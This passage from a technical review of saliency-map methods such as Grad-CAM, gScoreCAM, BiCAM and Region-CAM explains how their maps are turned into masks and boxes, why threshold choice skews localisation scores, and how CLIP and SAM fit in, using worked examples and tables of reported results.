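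Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues choose the layers by counting how many cells the target fills. A target that takes up a fraction $\rho$ of an image covers about $\rho HW$ cells of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. After enlargement, the brightest point of a map lies at the centre of a cell. A target at least two cells long in each direction always contains a cell centre, so the target should fill about four cells. If it fills fewer in the last layer, the method adds a map from a layer with a finer grid.

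Adding a finer layer to the map helped more with small objects than with large ones. In brain scans, pituitary tumours fill 1.4 percent of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell on the last layer's 8 by 8 grid. With that layer alone, the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 7.3 percent of scans. Adding a 30 by 30 layer, where the tumours fill about 13 cells, raised the share to 27.7 percent. For VOC objects that fill more than about a third of the photograph, the extra layer added only one percentage point.

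The decomposition adds about 3 percent to Grad-CAM's running time. The main drawback is that the concentrated maps cover less of a large object. On VOC, where objects fill 44 percent of the photograph on average, SVD-Fusion CAM had an IoU of 0.26, compared with 0.38 for Grad-CAM.

### From feature maps to patches

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, but its patch vectors can take their place. *gScoreCAM*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, applies this idea to a transformer version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images and captions. The transformer cuts a photograph into 49 patches and represents each by 768 numbers. A 50th vector, the class vector, gathers information from the patches and supplies the final output. Chen and colleagues removed the class vector and arranged the other 49 in a 7 by 7 grid, in the order of the patches. Each of the 768 positions in the vectors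 then gives a 7 by 7 grid of numbers, which Grad-CAM's formula treats as a channel.

In a transformer that computes its score from the class vector alone, the patch vectors output by the last layer don't affect the score. Their gradients are zero, so a Grad-CAM map made from them would be blank. Chen and colleagues therefore used the second-last layer, whose patch vectors can still affect the class vector through the attention in the last layer.

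Even at the right layer, the maps can be scattered, and there are several likely reasons:

- Because attention mixes the patches, a bright cell marks where information sits in the grid, which can differ from where it came from in the photograph.
- Patch vectors contain negative numbers, unlike feature maps that have passed through a ReLU. A negative value multiplied by a negative channel weight is positive, so a cell can light up because a pattern that counts against the class is missing there.
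- The class vector draws strongly on some patches and hardly at all on others. Grad-CAM's averaging gives a channel the same weight in all of them, and a patch that the class vector ignored can still appear bright.

Methods designed for transformers deal with these problems in different ways. BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced, follows what the class vector takes from each patch. In an attention layer, the class vector receives from patch $p$ a value vector $v_p$ multiplied by an attention weight $\alpha_p$. BiCAM scores the patch by

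$$m_p = \alpha_p\,(v_p \cdot w_c)$$

where $w_c$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the class vector's output from that layer. It adds up the scores over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention computation, and over the last two thirds of the layers. There is no ReLU, so the map keeps its negative values. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" shows the elephant in red, as evidence for the class, and the zebra in blue, as evidence against it. The map for "zebra" reverses the colours.

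On VOC photographs, BiCAM had an IoU of 0.37, slightly above the 0.36 of AGCAM, an earlier method that also combines attention with gradients. Using all 12 layers lowered BiCAM's IoU to 0.28, and using only the last lowered it to 0.15. BiCAM also flattens the attention weights by dividing the softmax inputs by 2. Without this step its IoU was 0.105, so the 0.37 depends on weights that differ from those the model used. Su and Luo chose these settings on VOC, so the comparison with AGCAM somewhat favors BiCAM.

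DAVE, from Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), draws maps at the level of pixels, where gradients of transformers often show a grid that follows the edges of the patches. Wróbel and colleagues treat each layer as a multiplication whose factor depends on the input. For a single number this is $f(x) = a(x)\,x$, with the derivative

$$f'(x) = a(x) + a'(x)\,x$$

The second term can obscure the first. If $a(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(100x)$, then $a(x)$ stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but near $x = 1$ the second term swings between about −1 and 1. DAVE keeps only the first term. It repeats the calculation on 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the photograph, rotates the results back and averages them. Patterns that belong to the patch grid stay fixed while the photograph turns, so the averaging blurs them out. DAVE then multiplies the result by the photograph's pixel values.

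Wróbel and colleagues tested how often a map's brightest point fell inside the object in ImageNet photographs. On a standard vision transformer, DAVE scored 60 percent, the best earlier method 58 percent, and the plain gradient multiplied by the image 33 percent. On a newer version of the transformer, DAVE's lead over the best earlier method grew to 12 points. DAVE needs 50 forward and backward passes per map.

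These results show that specialised methods improve on raw gradients, but not how much they improve on Grad-CAM, because neither Su and Luo nor Wróbel and colleagues include it in their localisation comparisons.

### gScoreCAM for CLIP

CLIP compares the image and the text only at the end, and its matching score can replace the class score in any of these methods. But Grad-CAM works poorly even on the convolutional versions of CLIP. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the channels in these models respond to many different things, including written words. In the version they studied, the last layer has 3,072 channels on a 12 by 12 grid, and about 47 percent of Grad-CAM's channel weights are negative. They also measured how well the channels with high weights overlapped the target. Grad-CAM's weights scored 0.039, barely more than the 0.038 that equal weights would give.

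Score-CAM does much better but needs a forward pass for each of the 3,072 channels. To reduce this number, gScoreCAM first runs one forward and one backward pass, averages each channel's gradients as Grad-CAM does, and keeps only the 300 channels with the highest averages. It then masks the image with each of these channels and uses CLIP's matching scores as weights, as Score-CAM does.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each. They counted a map as correct if the box around its largest highlighted region had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

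| Method | Forward passes | Seconds per map | Correct boxes on COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.21 | 11.59 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 0.39 | 9.68 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 0.82 | 9.19 |
| Score-CAM | 3,073 | 55.75 | 20.43 |
| gScoreCAM | 301 | 7.40 | 20.83 |

gScoreCAM matches Score-CAM in about an eighth of the time. The gradients contribute less to this than the method's name suggests. With 300 channels picked at random, 18.55 percent of the boxes were still correct, far more than with Grad-CAM. Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM thus comes from masking the image, and choosing channels by gradient adds about two points.

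The method did not carry over well to transformers. On CLIP's transformer version, only 12.73 percent of the boxes were correct. That version also has a coarser grid, 7 by 7 instead of 12 by 12, so the drop does not come from the patch vectors alone.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a paper label reading "iPod" is stuck on an apple, and CLIP classifies the picture as an iPod with 99.7 percent confidence. The map for "Granny Smith" still covers the apple, and the map for "iPod" covers the label. Chen and colleagues conclude that CLIP can tell the two apart, and that the error arises because the task allows only one label for a picture of two things.

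### Maps from cross-attention

Models such as BLIP, whose matching head combines words and image patches before it scores them, allow a more direct method. The cross-attention weights form a table $C$ with a row for each word and a column for each patch. Backpropagation from the matching score gives a table $G$ of the same size, which holds the gradient of the score with respect to each attention weight. The map for word $t$ is the corresponding row of

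$$C \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(G)$$

*Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation* (Subramanian, Narasimhan et al., 2023) uses this version with BLIP and, following earlier work, takes both the attention weights and their gradients from the sixth layer. As in LayerCAM, each patch is weighted separately and only positive gradients count, but attention weights replace the feature maps.

Take the word "bill" and a photograph cut into just three patches, which show the bird's head, a branch and the sky.

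| | Head | Branch | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the patch | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of the matching score | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Positive part of the gradient | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 |

The word attends most to the branch, so a map of attention alone would highlight it. But the gradient for the branch is negative, meaning that more attention to it would lower the matching score. Multiplying attention by the gradient therefore removes the branch from the map. The head is then the brightest patch, and dividing by the largest value gives a map of 1, 0 and 0.08.

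For a phrase, Subramanian and colleagues average the maps of its words. If the word "silver" has the products 0.2, 0.04 and 0 for the same patches, the map for "silver bill" is 0.4, 0.02 and 0.025. The average weights every word equally, so a word with large values can dominate the phrase's map.

Subramanian and colleagues locate objects by taking the position of the map's highest value. Their system answers a question about an image by writing a short program, which can, for example, compare the positions of a carriage and a horse. Compared with a system that answered from captions alone, its accuracy rose most, by roughly 30 percent, on questions about positions such as left and right. This is indirect evidence that the highest value usually falls on the correct side of the image, but it does not test whether the map fits the object's outline.

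The gradient also measures the effect of changing each attention weight alone, even though a word's weights always add up to one, so the model cannot attend more to the head without attending less to something else. In the example, moving 0.1 of attention from the branch to the head would raise the matching score by about 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.3. A third of that rise would come from reducing attention to the branch, which the map leaves blank.

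## Turning the map into a mask or a box

Researchers usually turn a Grad-CAM map into a mask or a box with a recipe that dates from CAM:

1. Enlarge the map to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation.
2. Scale the values so that the brightest pixel becomes 1.
3. Choose a threshold, and put every pixel that reaches it in the mask.
4. Find the connected pieces of the mask, and keep only the largest.
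5. For a box, draw the smallest upright rectangle that contains this piece.

Because the grid is coarse, the position of the mask's edge depends on the threshold. In the enlarged map, values fall linearly from the centre of a cell with the value 1 to the centre of a neighbouring cell with the value 0. A threshold of 15 percent of the maximum therefore puts the edge 85 percent of the way to the neighbour's centre, and a threshold of 45 percent puts it 55 percent of the way. On a 224-pixel photograph, this difference is about 5 pixels on each side of the object with a 14 by 14 grid and about 10 pixels with a 7 by 7 grid.

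Step 2 has two common versions. One divides all values by the maximum. The other, min-max scaling, first subtracts the lowest value, so that the darkest pixel becomes 0. The two agree on a Grad-CAM map that contains a zero, but a CAM map can have negative values. Min-max scaling then gives every cell except the brightest a higher value than division by the maximum, as in the worked example without its ReLU. A reported threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the scaling is known. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reports one method whose paper describes dividing by the maximum but whose code uses min-max scaling, both with a threshold of 0.15.

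Step 4 assumes that the photograph shows one large object. If two birds sit far apart, only one gets a box. If they sit close together, a low threshold may join them into one piece, while a higher one may separate them.

There is no agreed threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15 percent of the map's maximum value for Grad-CAM, and Zhou and colleagues used 20 percent for CAM. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) used 35 percent for a method that produces more even maps. *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 45 percent to find ships and aircraft in radar images.

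### One map, several thresholds

After scaling, the Grad-CAM map of the worked example is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose the true object fills five cells: the middle cell of the top row, and the middle and right cells of the two rows below. The smallest box around it is three cells high and two wide. To keep the arithmetic simple, each cell stands for one pixel.

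| Threshold | Cells in the mask | IoU of the mask | IoU of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 6/6 = 1.0 |
| 35% or 45% | 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 60% | 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

Most tests count a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. By that rule, the box from the 45 percent threshold is correct and the box from the 60 percent threshold is not, even though both come from the same map.

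At the 15 percent threshold, the box is perfect even though the mask lacks the object's bottom right cell, because the rectangle covers that corner anyway. No threshold above zero would add the cell to the mask, because the map's value there is zero. A threshold of zero would add it along with the whole background, and the mask's IoU would fall to 5/9, or 0.56.

### When a new threshold looks like a better map

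Now suppose a second method produces the square root of every value in this map. The cells keep the same order, so the second map contains no new information about where the object is. But 0.25 becomes 0.5, and 0.5 becomes 0.71. At a threshold of 60 percent, the second map gives three cells and a correct box, while the first gives one cell and a wrong box. A test at 60 percent would show the second method to be better, but the two would tie if each could use its own best threshold.

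Choe and colleagues argue that much of the reported progress in weakly supervised localisation, which means finding objects with a model trained only on labels for whole images, came from how researchers applied and chose thresholds. Between 2016 and 2019, the published share of bird photographs with both the right label and a correct box rose from 49.4 to 62.3 percent, and the share on ImageNet rose from 43.6 to 48.7 percent. Most of the new methods hid or erased parts of the image during training to make the network respond to more of the object. This spread the bright area of the map, which changes what a fixed threshold keeps. Some researchers also chose thresholds by looking at a few example pictures, while others checked their settings on the test photographs.

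To separate the map from the threshold, Choe and colleagues proposed two measures. Both use the map for the correct class, so that a wrong label no longer counts as a failure to locate. For collections with true boxes, they first compute the share of $N$ photographs whose box is good enough at a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{box}(s_n,\tau),\,B_n\big) \ge \delta\right]$$

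Here $s_n$ is the scaled map of photograph $n$, $B_n$ is its true box, $\delta$ is the required IoU, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. MaxBoxAcc is the highest value over all thresholds, with $\delta$ set to 0.5. Each method is therefore scored at its own best threshold, which is still the same for every photograph.

For collections with true masks, they use pixel average precision, or PxAP. At each threshold, precision is the share of the mask's pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that lie in the mask. Going through the thresholds from high to low,

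$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_l \mathrm{PxPrec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_l) - \mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

In the example, the mask grows from one cell to three, four and nine. Recall rises from 0.2 to 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Precision is 1 until the last step, when it falls to 5/9. PxAP is therefore 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 5/9, or about 0.91. The square-root map gets the same score, because PxAP depends only on the order of the cells.

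Choe and colleagues then trained CAM and five later methods on three network types and three image collections: ImageNet, a set of 200 bird species, and part of OpenImages, which contains everyday photographs. They tried 30 random settings for each combination, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. For each collection, they chose every method's settings using the same small set of images with location labels, ten per class for ImageNet, about five for the birds and 25 for OpenImages. The table shows CAM's score, averaged over the three networks, and how far the other methods were above or below it. The scores are MaxBoxAcc for ImageNet and the birds, and PxAP for OpenImages.

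| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek: hides random squares of the image | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL: erases the brightest region for a second classifier | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG: trains on rough masks from its own maps | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL: drops the brightest places in the feature maps | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
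| CutMix: pastes in pieces of other images | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The largest average gain over CAM was 0.2 points. ADL improved on CAM for the birds but did worse on the other two collections.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, found that the best thresholds also differed widely between collections and between networks. A threshold taken from one paper may therefore work badly on another network or on other photographs. The longer version also replaced MaxBoxAcc with a stricter measure, which averages the results for required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and uses the boxes around all connected pieces instead of only the largest. In the worked example, the box at 45 percent would pass at 0.3 and 0.5 and fail at 0.7. Choe and colleagues also stopped testing each network at its best moment in training,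 since localisation accuracy fluctuates early on and its peak is partly due to chance. After these changes, all five methods averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM.

The warning about thresholds also applies to Grad-CAM, although these tests did not include it. All the networks ended in the way CAM requires, and on such networks Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM except for the ReLU.

### Why some location labels are necessary

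Choe and colleagues also give a reason why no amount of tuning on image labels alone can solve the problem. Imagine a perfect score for every patch of a photograph, the true probability that the image shows a duck given that patch. Ducks often swim with their feet under water, so a patch of water may be better evidence for a duck than a patch with feet. If the score is 0.95 for a head, 0.7 for water and 0.6 for feet, every threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. Choe and colleagues prove that a correct threshold exists only if no background patch scores above an object patch. For the duck, this depends on the ratio

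$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{p(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}$$

which must be at least 1. Adding photographs of water without ducks raises $p(\text{water})$ and so the ratio. Otherwise, information about location has to come from somewhere else, and in practice it often comes in when researchers choose the threshold and other settings.

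With a few location labels, it may be better to train on them directly. Choe and colleagues trained a simple network to mark the object's pixels, using only the small labelled sets from their comparison. It averaged 75.7, against CAM's 63.8, and scored 92.0 on the birds. In the longer version, one labelled photograph per species was enough to beat CAM on the birds, and three per class were enough on ImageNet. Such a network doesn't show what a classifier relied on, so it can replace the map only for locating objects.

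### Choosing the threshold without true boxes

Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, argue that Choe and colleagues' procedure still makes the methods look better than they are. MaxBoxAcc picks the threshold using the true boxes of the test photographs, which nobody would have in real use. Labelling the images used to choose settings also takes a lot of work, since ten per class comes to 10,000 for ImageNet.

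Murtaza and colleagues propose generating approximate boxes for a separate validation set and using them to choose both the model and the threshold, which then stays fixed for the test photographs. The boxes come from one of three tools. Selective Search merges similar neighbouring regions and needs no training. A region proposal network (RPN) has learned from labelled boxes to find objects of any kind. With CLIP, the researchers make a map from the class name, threshold it automatically and take the largest box. Selective Search and the RPN suggest many boxes per image, so the researchers keep those that contain the brightest point of a classifier's CAM map. If several remain, they take the one whose contents the classifier scores highest.

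They also tested a procedure that uses no boxes, choosing the model by its classification accuracy and the threshold by Otsu's method. Otsu's method tries every threshold and picks the one that makes the values within each group, object and background, as similar as possible. On the map of the worked example, it would keep three cells, the same as a threshold of 45 percent. The table gives MaxBoxAcc for CAM on one type of network.

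| How the model and threshold were chosen | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| True boxes, threshold from the test photographs | 70.4 | 64.1 |
| True boxes, threshold from the validation photographs | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Boxes from the RPN | 68.9 | 62.9 |
| Boxes from CLIP | 68.0 | 63.9 |
| Boxes from Selective Search | 22.8 | 45.9 |
| No boxes, Otsu's method | 29.4 | 46.8 |

Taking the threshold from the test photographs adds only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Having no location information lowers the score far more, by about 41 points on the birds. The objection is therefore right in principle, but CAM's larger problem is that it needs reasonably good boxes of some kind.

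The threshold alone can change the score considerably. On the bird photographs, Selective Search's boxes had an average IoU of only 0.40 with the true boxes, compared with 0.71 for the RPN's. When Murtaza and colleagues chose the model with the Selective Search boxes but the threshold with the true boxes, CAM scored 61.2 on the birds. When they chose both with the Selective Search boxes, the score fell to 22.8.

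The two tools that worked had learned from other data. The RPN's training data included box labels from collections such as PASCAL VOC, and CLIP learned from millions of captioned images. The protocol saves the user from drawing boxes, but part of the location information still comes from boxes that people drew for other datasets.

### A threshold for each image

A single threshold for a whole collection can still be wrong for many of its images. Sun and colleagues found that, in their radar images, a threshold of 30 percent included too much background, while thresholds above 45 percent covered only part of the target. When they compared three thresholds on several images, the best one varied by image. They judged this from example pictures, not a score over the whole test set.

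*Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation* (Zhai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to choose the threshold for each photograph without a true mask. The method builds on an experiment in which the researchers gradually enlarged a mask over an object and let the network see only what was inside. The classifier's usual training error was already close to zero when the mask covered only part of the object, because softmax turns a modest lead in score into near certainty. The score before softmax kept rising until the mask reached the object's edge, so it better indicates the object's full extent.

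Their method applies the same idea to the background. It tries a series of thresholds and adds two numbers for each resulting mask. The first is the class score the network gives when its input is only the area outside the mask, as a share of its score for the whole photograph. The second is a penalty for the mask's area. A mask that is too small leaves much of the score outside, and one that is too large has a high penalty. The method chooses the threshold with the lowest sum.

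On PASCAL VOC, this raised CAM's mean IoU, the average IoU across classes, from 48.8 to 49.5 percent. Four other methods gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points. Zhai and colleagues' own maps gained the least, which they attribute to the maps having few uncertain regions. The gains are small considering how much the best threshold varied between photographs. The two numbers may be poor at picking the threshold, or the maps may be so incomplete that even the right threshold can't help much.

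### Maps that depend less on the threshold

Another approach is to make the map flatter within the object and darker outside it, so that many thresholds give the same mask. Region-CAM, Cai and Abhayaratne's method, starts from the gradients alone. At each of several layers it adds up the positive gradients over all channels, and then it adds up the layers:

$$S^c_{ij} = \sum_l \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{l,k}_{ij}}\right)$$

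where $A^{l,k}$ is channel $k$ of layer $l$, after enlargement to a common size. The result, $S^c_{ij}$, is noisy. The feature maps then serve a separate purpose. A clustering algorithm sorts the positions of each layer into ten groups with similar feature values, and Region-CAM replaces every value in a group by the group's average. It starts with a deep layer, whose groups roughly separate the object from the background, and moves to earlier layers, whose groups follow the object's edges more closely.

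If one group consisted of exactly the five object cells in the worked example, its average would be (0.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 0.45. All five cells would have this value and the background would have zero, so after scaling, any threshold above zero would give a perfect mask, including the missing corner. But a group containing parts of both the bird and the branch would spread the brightness to the branch.

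A good part of the method's accuracy comes from the averaging. On PASCAL VOC, the mean IoU was 54.1 percent for the summed gradients alone and 60.1 percent for the averaged map. With boxes cut at 35 percent, averaging raised the share of ImageNet photographs with both the right label and a correct box from 43.1 to 51.7 percent.

Cai and Abhayaratne also averaged the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. With the best threshold for each method, LayerCAM has a mean IoU of 54.0 percent on PASCAL VOC and CAM has 46.5 percent. Averaged over all thresholds, the two are level at 26.6 and 26.8 percent, because LayerCAM makes a few points very bright and leaves most of the object dim. Region-CAM averages 38.4 percent. The best-threshold figure indicates what a user with location labels could reach, while the average indicates how much harm a badly chosen threshold does. The average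 also includes thresholds close to 0 and 1 that nobody would use, so it favours flat maps somewhat too strongly.

### Masks as seeds for segmentation networks

A segmentation network gives every pixel a class, and normally learns from masks that people have drawn. To avoid drawing them, researchers use masks from saliency maps as rough initial training labels, called seeds. If a photograph contains several classes, each pixel gets the class whose map is brightest there, or is labelled background if every map is below the threshold. Most methods then refine the seeds and train the segmentation network on the refined masks.

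Selvaraju and colleagues put Grad-CAM seeds into an existing method called SEC, short for "seed, expand and constrain". While the network trains, SEC expands the seeds to regions of a reasonable size and constrains them to the boundaries of objects. Without the seeds, the network fails to place the objects correctly. The two failures described earlier also reflect this heavy dependence on seeds. The network marked two people's faces without their clothes because the expansion did not carry the label from the faces to the clothes, and it missed some thin bicycles altogether because the seeds contained too little of them to expand.

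Refinement can correct much of the error in the seeds. Zhai and colleagues used IRN, which learns from the seeds where the boundaries between objects lie and spreads each label outwards until it meets one. IRN raised the mean IoU of plain CAM seeds from 48.8 to 66.3 percent. When they combined the CAM seeds with their own maps, the seeds improved by 9.4 points but the refined masks by only 4.8, so refinement made up for about half of the difference in the seeds.

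It helps less when the seed is in the wrong place. Zhai and colleagues' maps were worse than plain CAM for boats because the network had learned to associate water with boats, as in the duck example. Adding their maps to the CAM seeds improved most classes but lowered the IoU for boats from 38.8 to 30.4 percent. Combining their method with one that trains on extra photographs of misleading backgrounds, in line with Choe and colleagues' argument, raised the IoU for boats by 16 points.

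### Sharper edges with SAM

SAM, the general segmentation model, draws much more precise outlines than a 14 by 14 grid can give. It does not name what it outlines, so the map is still necessary to pick the right outline. *Segment Anything Model (SAM) Enhanced Pseudo Labels for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes a simple way to combine the two. SAM first outlines everything it can find in the photograph. The method then gives each outline the class whose seed overlaps it most, and keeps the outline if the seed covers enough of it or if enough of the seed lies inside it.

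In the worked example, suppose that SAM outlines the five-cell object exactly. At a threshold of 60 percent, the seed is a single cell. It covers only a fifth of the outline but lies entirely inside it, so the method keeps the outline and the IoU rises from 0.2 to 1. This corrects a threshold error that would have counted as a miss. If the brightest cell had been on the branch, the same rule would have kept a precise outline of the branch and labeled it as the bird, and a captioner given this mask would describe the branch.

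SAM can correct a seed that covers only part of an object or extends slightly past its edge, as long as most of the seed is on the object. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) reports that SAM had difficulty in tests where it was unclear what belonged to a class.

Cai and Abhayaratne object to using SAM in methods described as learning from image labels alone, since SAM was trained on more than a billion masks. The objection matters for comparing methods fairly, but less for somebody who only wants a good mask.

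Object parts are harder for SAM than whole objects. *Guided SAM* (van Rooij and Burghouts, 2025) trains small classifiers to decide whether a patch, about a fourteenth of the image wide and high, contains a given car part. It groups neighbouring patches classified as containing the part into a region, then prompts SAM with that region and the centre of the patch with the highest classifier confidence. With 64 training images, its average IoU over nine kinds of car part was 0.49. VLPart, a model trained specifically on parts, reached 0.37, and a version of SAM guided by a text-based object detector reached 0.12, mostly because it outlined the whole car.

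Given one patch with the part and one without, the patch classifiers scored the one with the part higher about 98.5 percent of the time. Yet the average IoU was below 0.5, and SAM sometimes outlined more than the part, or a piece of the background. Patches with a given part are rare, so even good classifiers can produce false positives, but some of the error probably comes from the outlines. Van Rooij and Burghouts point out that the border between a car's bonnet and the rest of its body is not always clear, and a correct starting point does not specify where the part ends.

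## How accurately the masks cover objects and parts

Selvaraju and colleagues published the first scores for Grad-CAM's boxes in 2017, comparing Grad-CAM with three earlier methods on ImageNet photographs. They reported top-1 and top-5 localisation error. Top-1 error counts a prediction as wrong if either the label or the box is wrong. For top-5 error, the network may give five labels, each with its own box, and needs only one correct pair.

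| Method | Wrong label, top-1 (%) | Localisation error, top-1 (%) | Localisation error, top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 30.38 | 56.51 | 46.41 |
| CAM on the rebuilt VGG-16 | 33.40 | 57.20 | 45.14 |
| Pixel gradients on VGG-16 | 30.38 | 61.12 | 51.46 |
| c-MWP, which traces a class back through the network as a chain of probabilities | 30.38 | 70.92 | 63.04 |

Grad-CAM has a narrow top-1 lead over CAM because the rebuilt VGG-16 that CAM needs mislabels another 3 percent of the photographs. The original VGG-16 labelled 69.6 percent of the photographs correctly, and 43.5 percent had both the right label and a correct Grad-CAM box, so the box was correct in 62.5 percent of the correctly labelled photographs. The same calculation gives 64.3 percent for CAM, which also has the lower top-5 error. CAM's small advantage fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a network that averages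 its feature maps during training responds to more of the object.

### The pointing game

A box depends on a threshold, but the pointing game, a test that the developers of c-MWP introduced, does without one. The evaluator gives the method the name of a class that is present in the photograph and finds the brightest point of the resulting map. If the point lies on any object of that class, it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss:

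$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Because the tested class is always present, highlighting arbitrary places for absent classes does not lower a method's score. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules to penalise this. They computed maps for GoogLeNet's top five predicted classes and rejected a class if its map's highest value fell below a set level. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. The highest value has to be taken before the map is rescaled, since every rescaled map has a maximum of 1.

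Under these rules, Grad-CAM scored 70.58 percent and c-MWP 60.30 percent. Some of the difference probably comes from the rejections, because c-MWP tended to highlight arbitrary regions for classes not in the photograph.

A hit gives little information about how much of the object the map covers. In the worked example, where the object fills five of nine cells, a map with a single bright cell in the centre scores a hit, and so does a map that is brightest in the centre and almost as bright everywhere else. Thresholding these maps at 15 percent gives masks of one cell and nine cells, with IoUs of 0.2 and 0.56, and neither mask has the object's shape.

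Large objects also make hits easy. In the VOC photographs that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, objects fill 44 percent of the picture on average, so a random point would hit almost half the time.

### Whole objects and parts in CLIP

With a model that matches images to text, the same method can be used to look for an object or one of its parts by changing the phrase. Chen and colleagues tested gScoreCAM and competing methods this way on three image collections. Most ImageNet-v2 photographs show one main object, while COCO photographs show scenes with several. PartImageNet adds outlines of parts, such as a bird's head, body, wing, foot and tail, to ImageNet photographs. The prompt was the class name for whole objects and the class name followed by the part name for parts. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes for the larger of the two convolutional CLIP models they tested.

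| Method | Objects, ImageNet-v2 | Objects, COCO | Parts, PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.90 | 11.59 | 10.91 |
| LayerCAM | 43.70 | 9.19 | 12.42 |
| Score-CAM | 57.78 | 20.43 | 15.76 |
| gScoreCAM | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 |

The ImageNet-v2 column uses Choe and colleagues' later, more generous measure, which applies the best single threshold to the whole collection and averages results over three required IoUs. The COCO and PartImageNet columns both use Otsu's method to choose a threshold for each image and require an IoU of 0.5. The fall from 56.61 to 16.34 percent therefore overstates how much harder parts are than whole objects. Between COCO and PartImageNet, gScoreCAM drops only 4.5 points and Grad-CAM less than one.

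The high scores on ImageNet-v2 are less impressive than they look, because Chen and colleagues cite a baseline of 52.5 percent for a blurred spot placed in the middle of every photograph. Grad-CAM scored well below this baseline, and gScoreCAM only 4 points above it. COCO and PartImageNet are more informative because their targets vary in size and position.

Most targets in those two collections are small, and about nine in ten PartImageNet targets fill less than a third of the photograph. On these targets gScoreCAM had a higher IoU than Score-CAM. Score-CAM did better on the largest targets, probably because its maps spread further. Every method had a lower IoU on crowded scenes. On COCO photographs with four or more classes, gScoreCAM's median IoU was about 0.03 above Score-CAM's and 0.07 to 0.10 above Grad-CAM's.

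A map can produce a correct box for a part without responding to the part's name. The body makes up most of a bird, so a map for "goldfinch body" that covered the whole goldfinch could still pass at an IoU of 0.5, though the same map would fail for the foot.

### Which parts the maps reach

Comparing a map for the class "goldfinch" with the outline of each part can also show which parts the map covers. Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), in *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, made this comparison for 4,598 photographs from PartImageNet and 4,465 from PASCAL-Part, a version of PASCAL VOC with outlined parts. They computed Grad-CAM maps, merged maps from several image scales, and kept everything above half of the map's maximum value as the mask.

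For each part, recall is the share of the part's pixels that the mask covers. Precision is harder to define. The map belongs to the whole object, so nothing indicates which of its bright pixels are "for" the head and which for the tail. Tursun and colleagues therefore use the precision of the whole object, the share of the mask that lies anywhere on it, and combine the two in an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

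Suppose a bird's head fills 2 cells, its body 10 and its tail 2, and the mask covers only the head and half of the body. Precision is 1 because the whole mask lies on the bird. The head has a recall and an F1 score of 1, the body has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67, and the tail scores 0 on both. The head scores 1 because the mask covers all of it, although the IoU between mask and head is only 2/7, or 0.29. A mask of the whole bird would score 1 for every part, so the measure can show which parts a map favours but not whether the map singles out a part.

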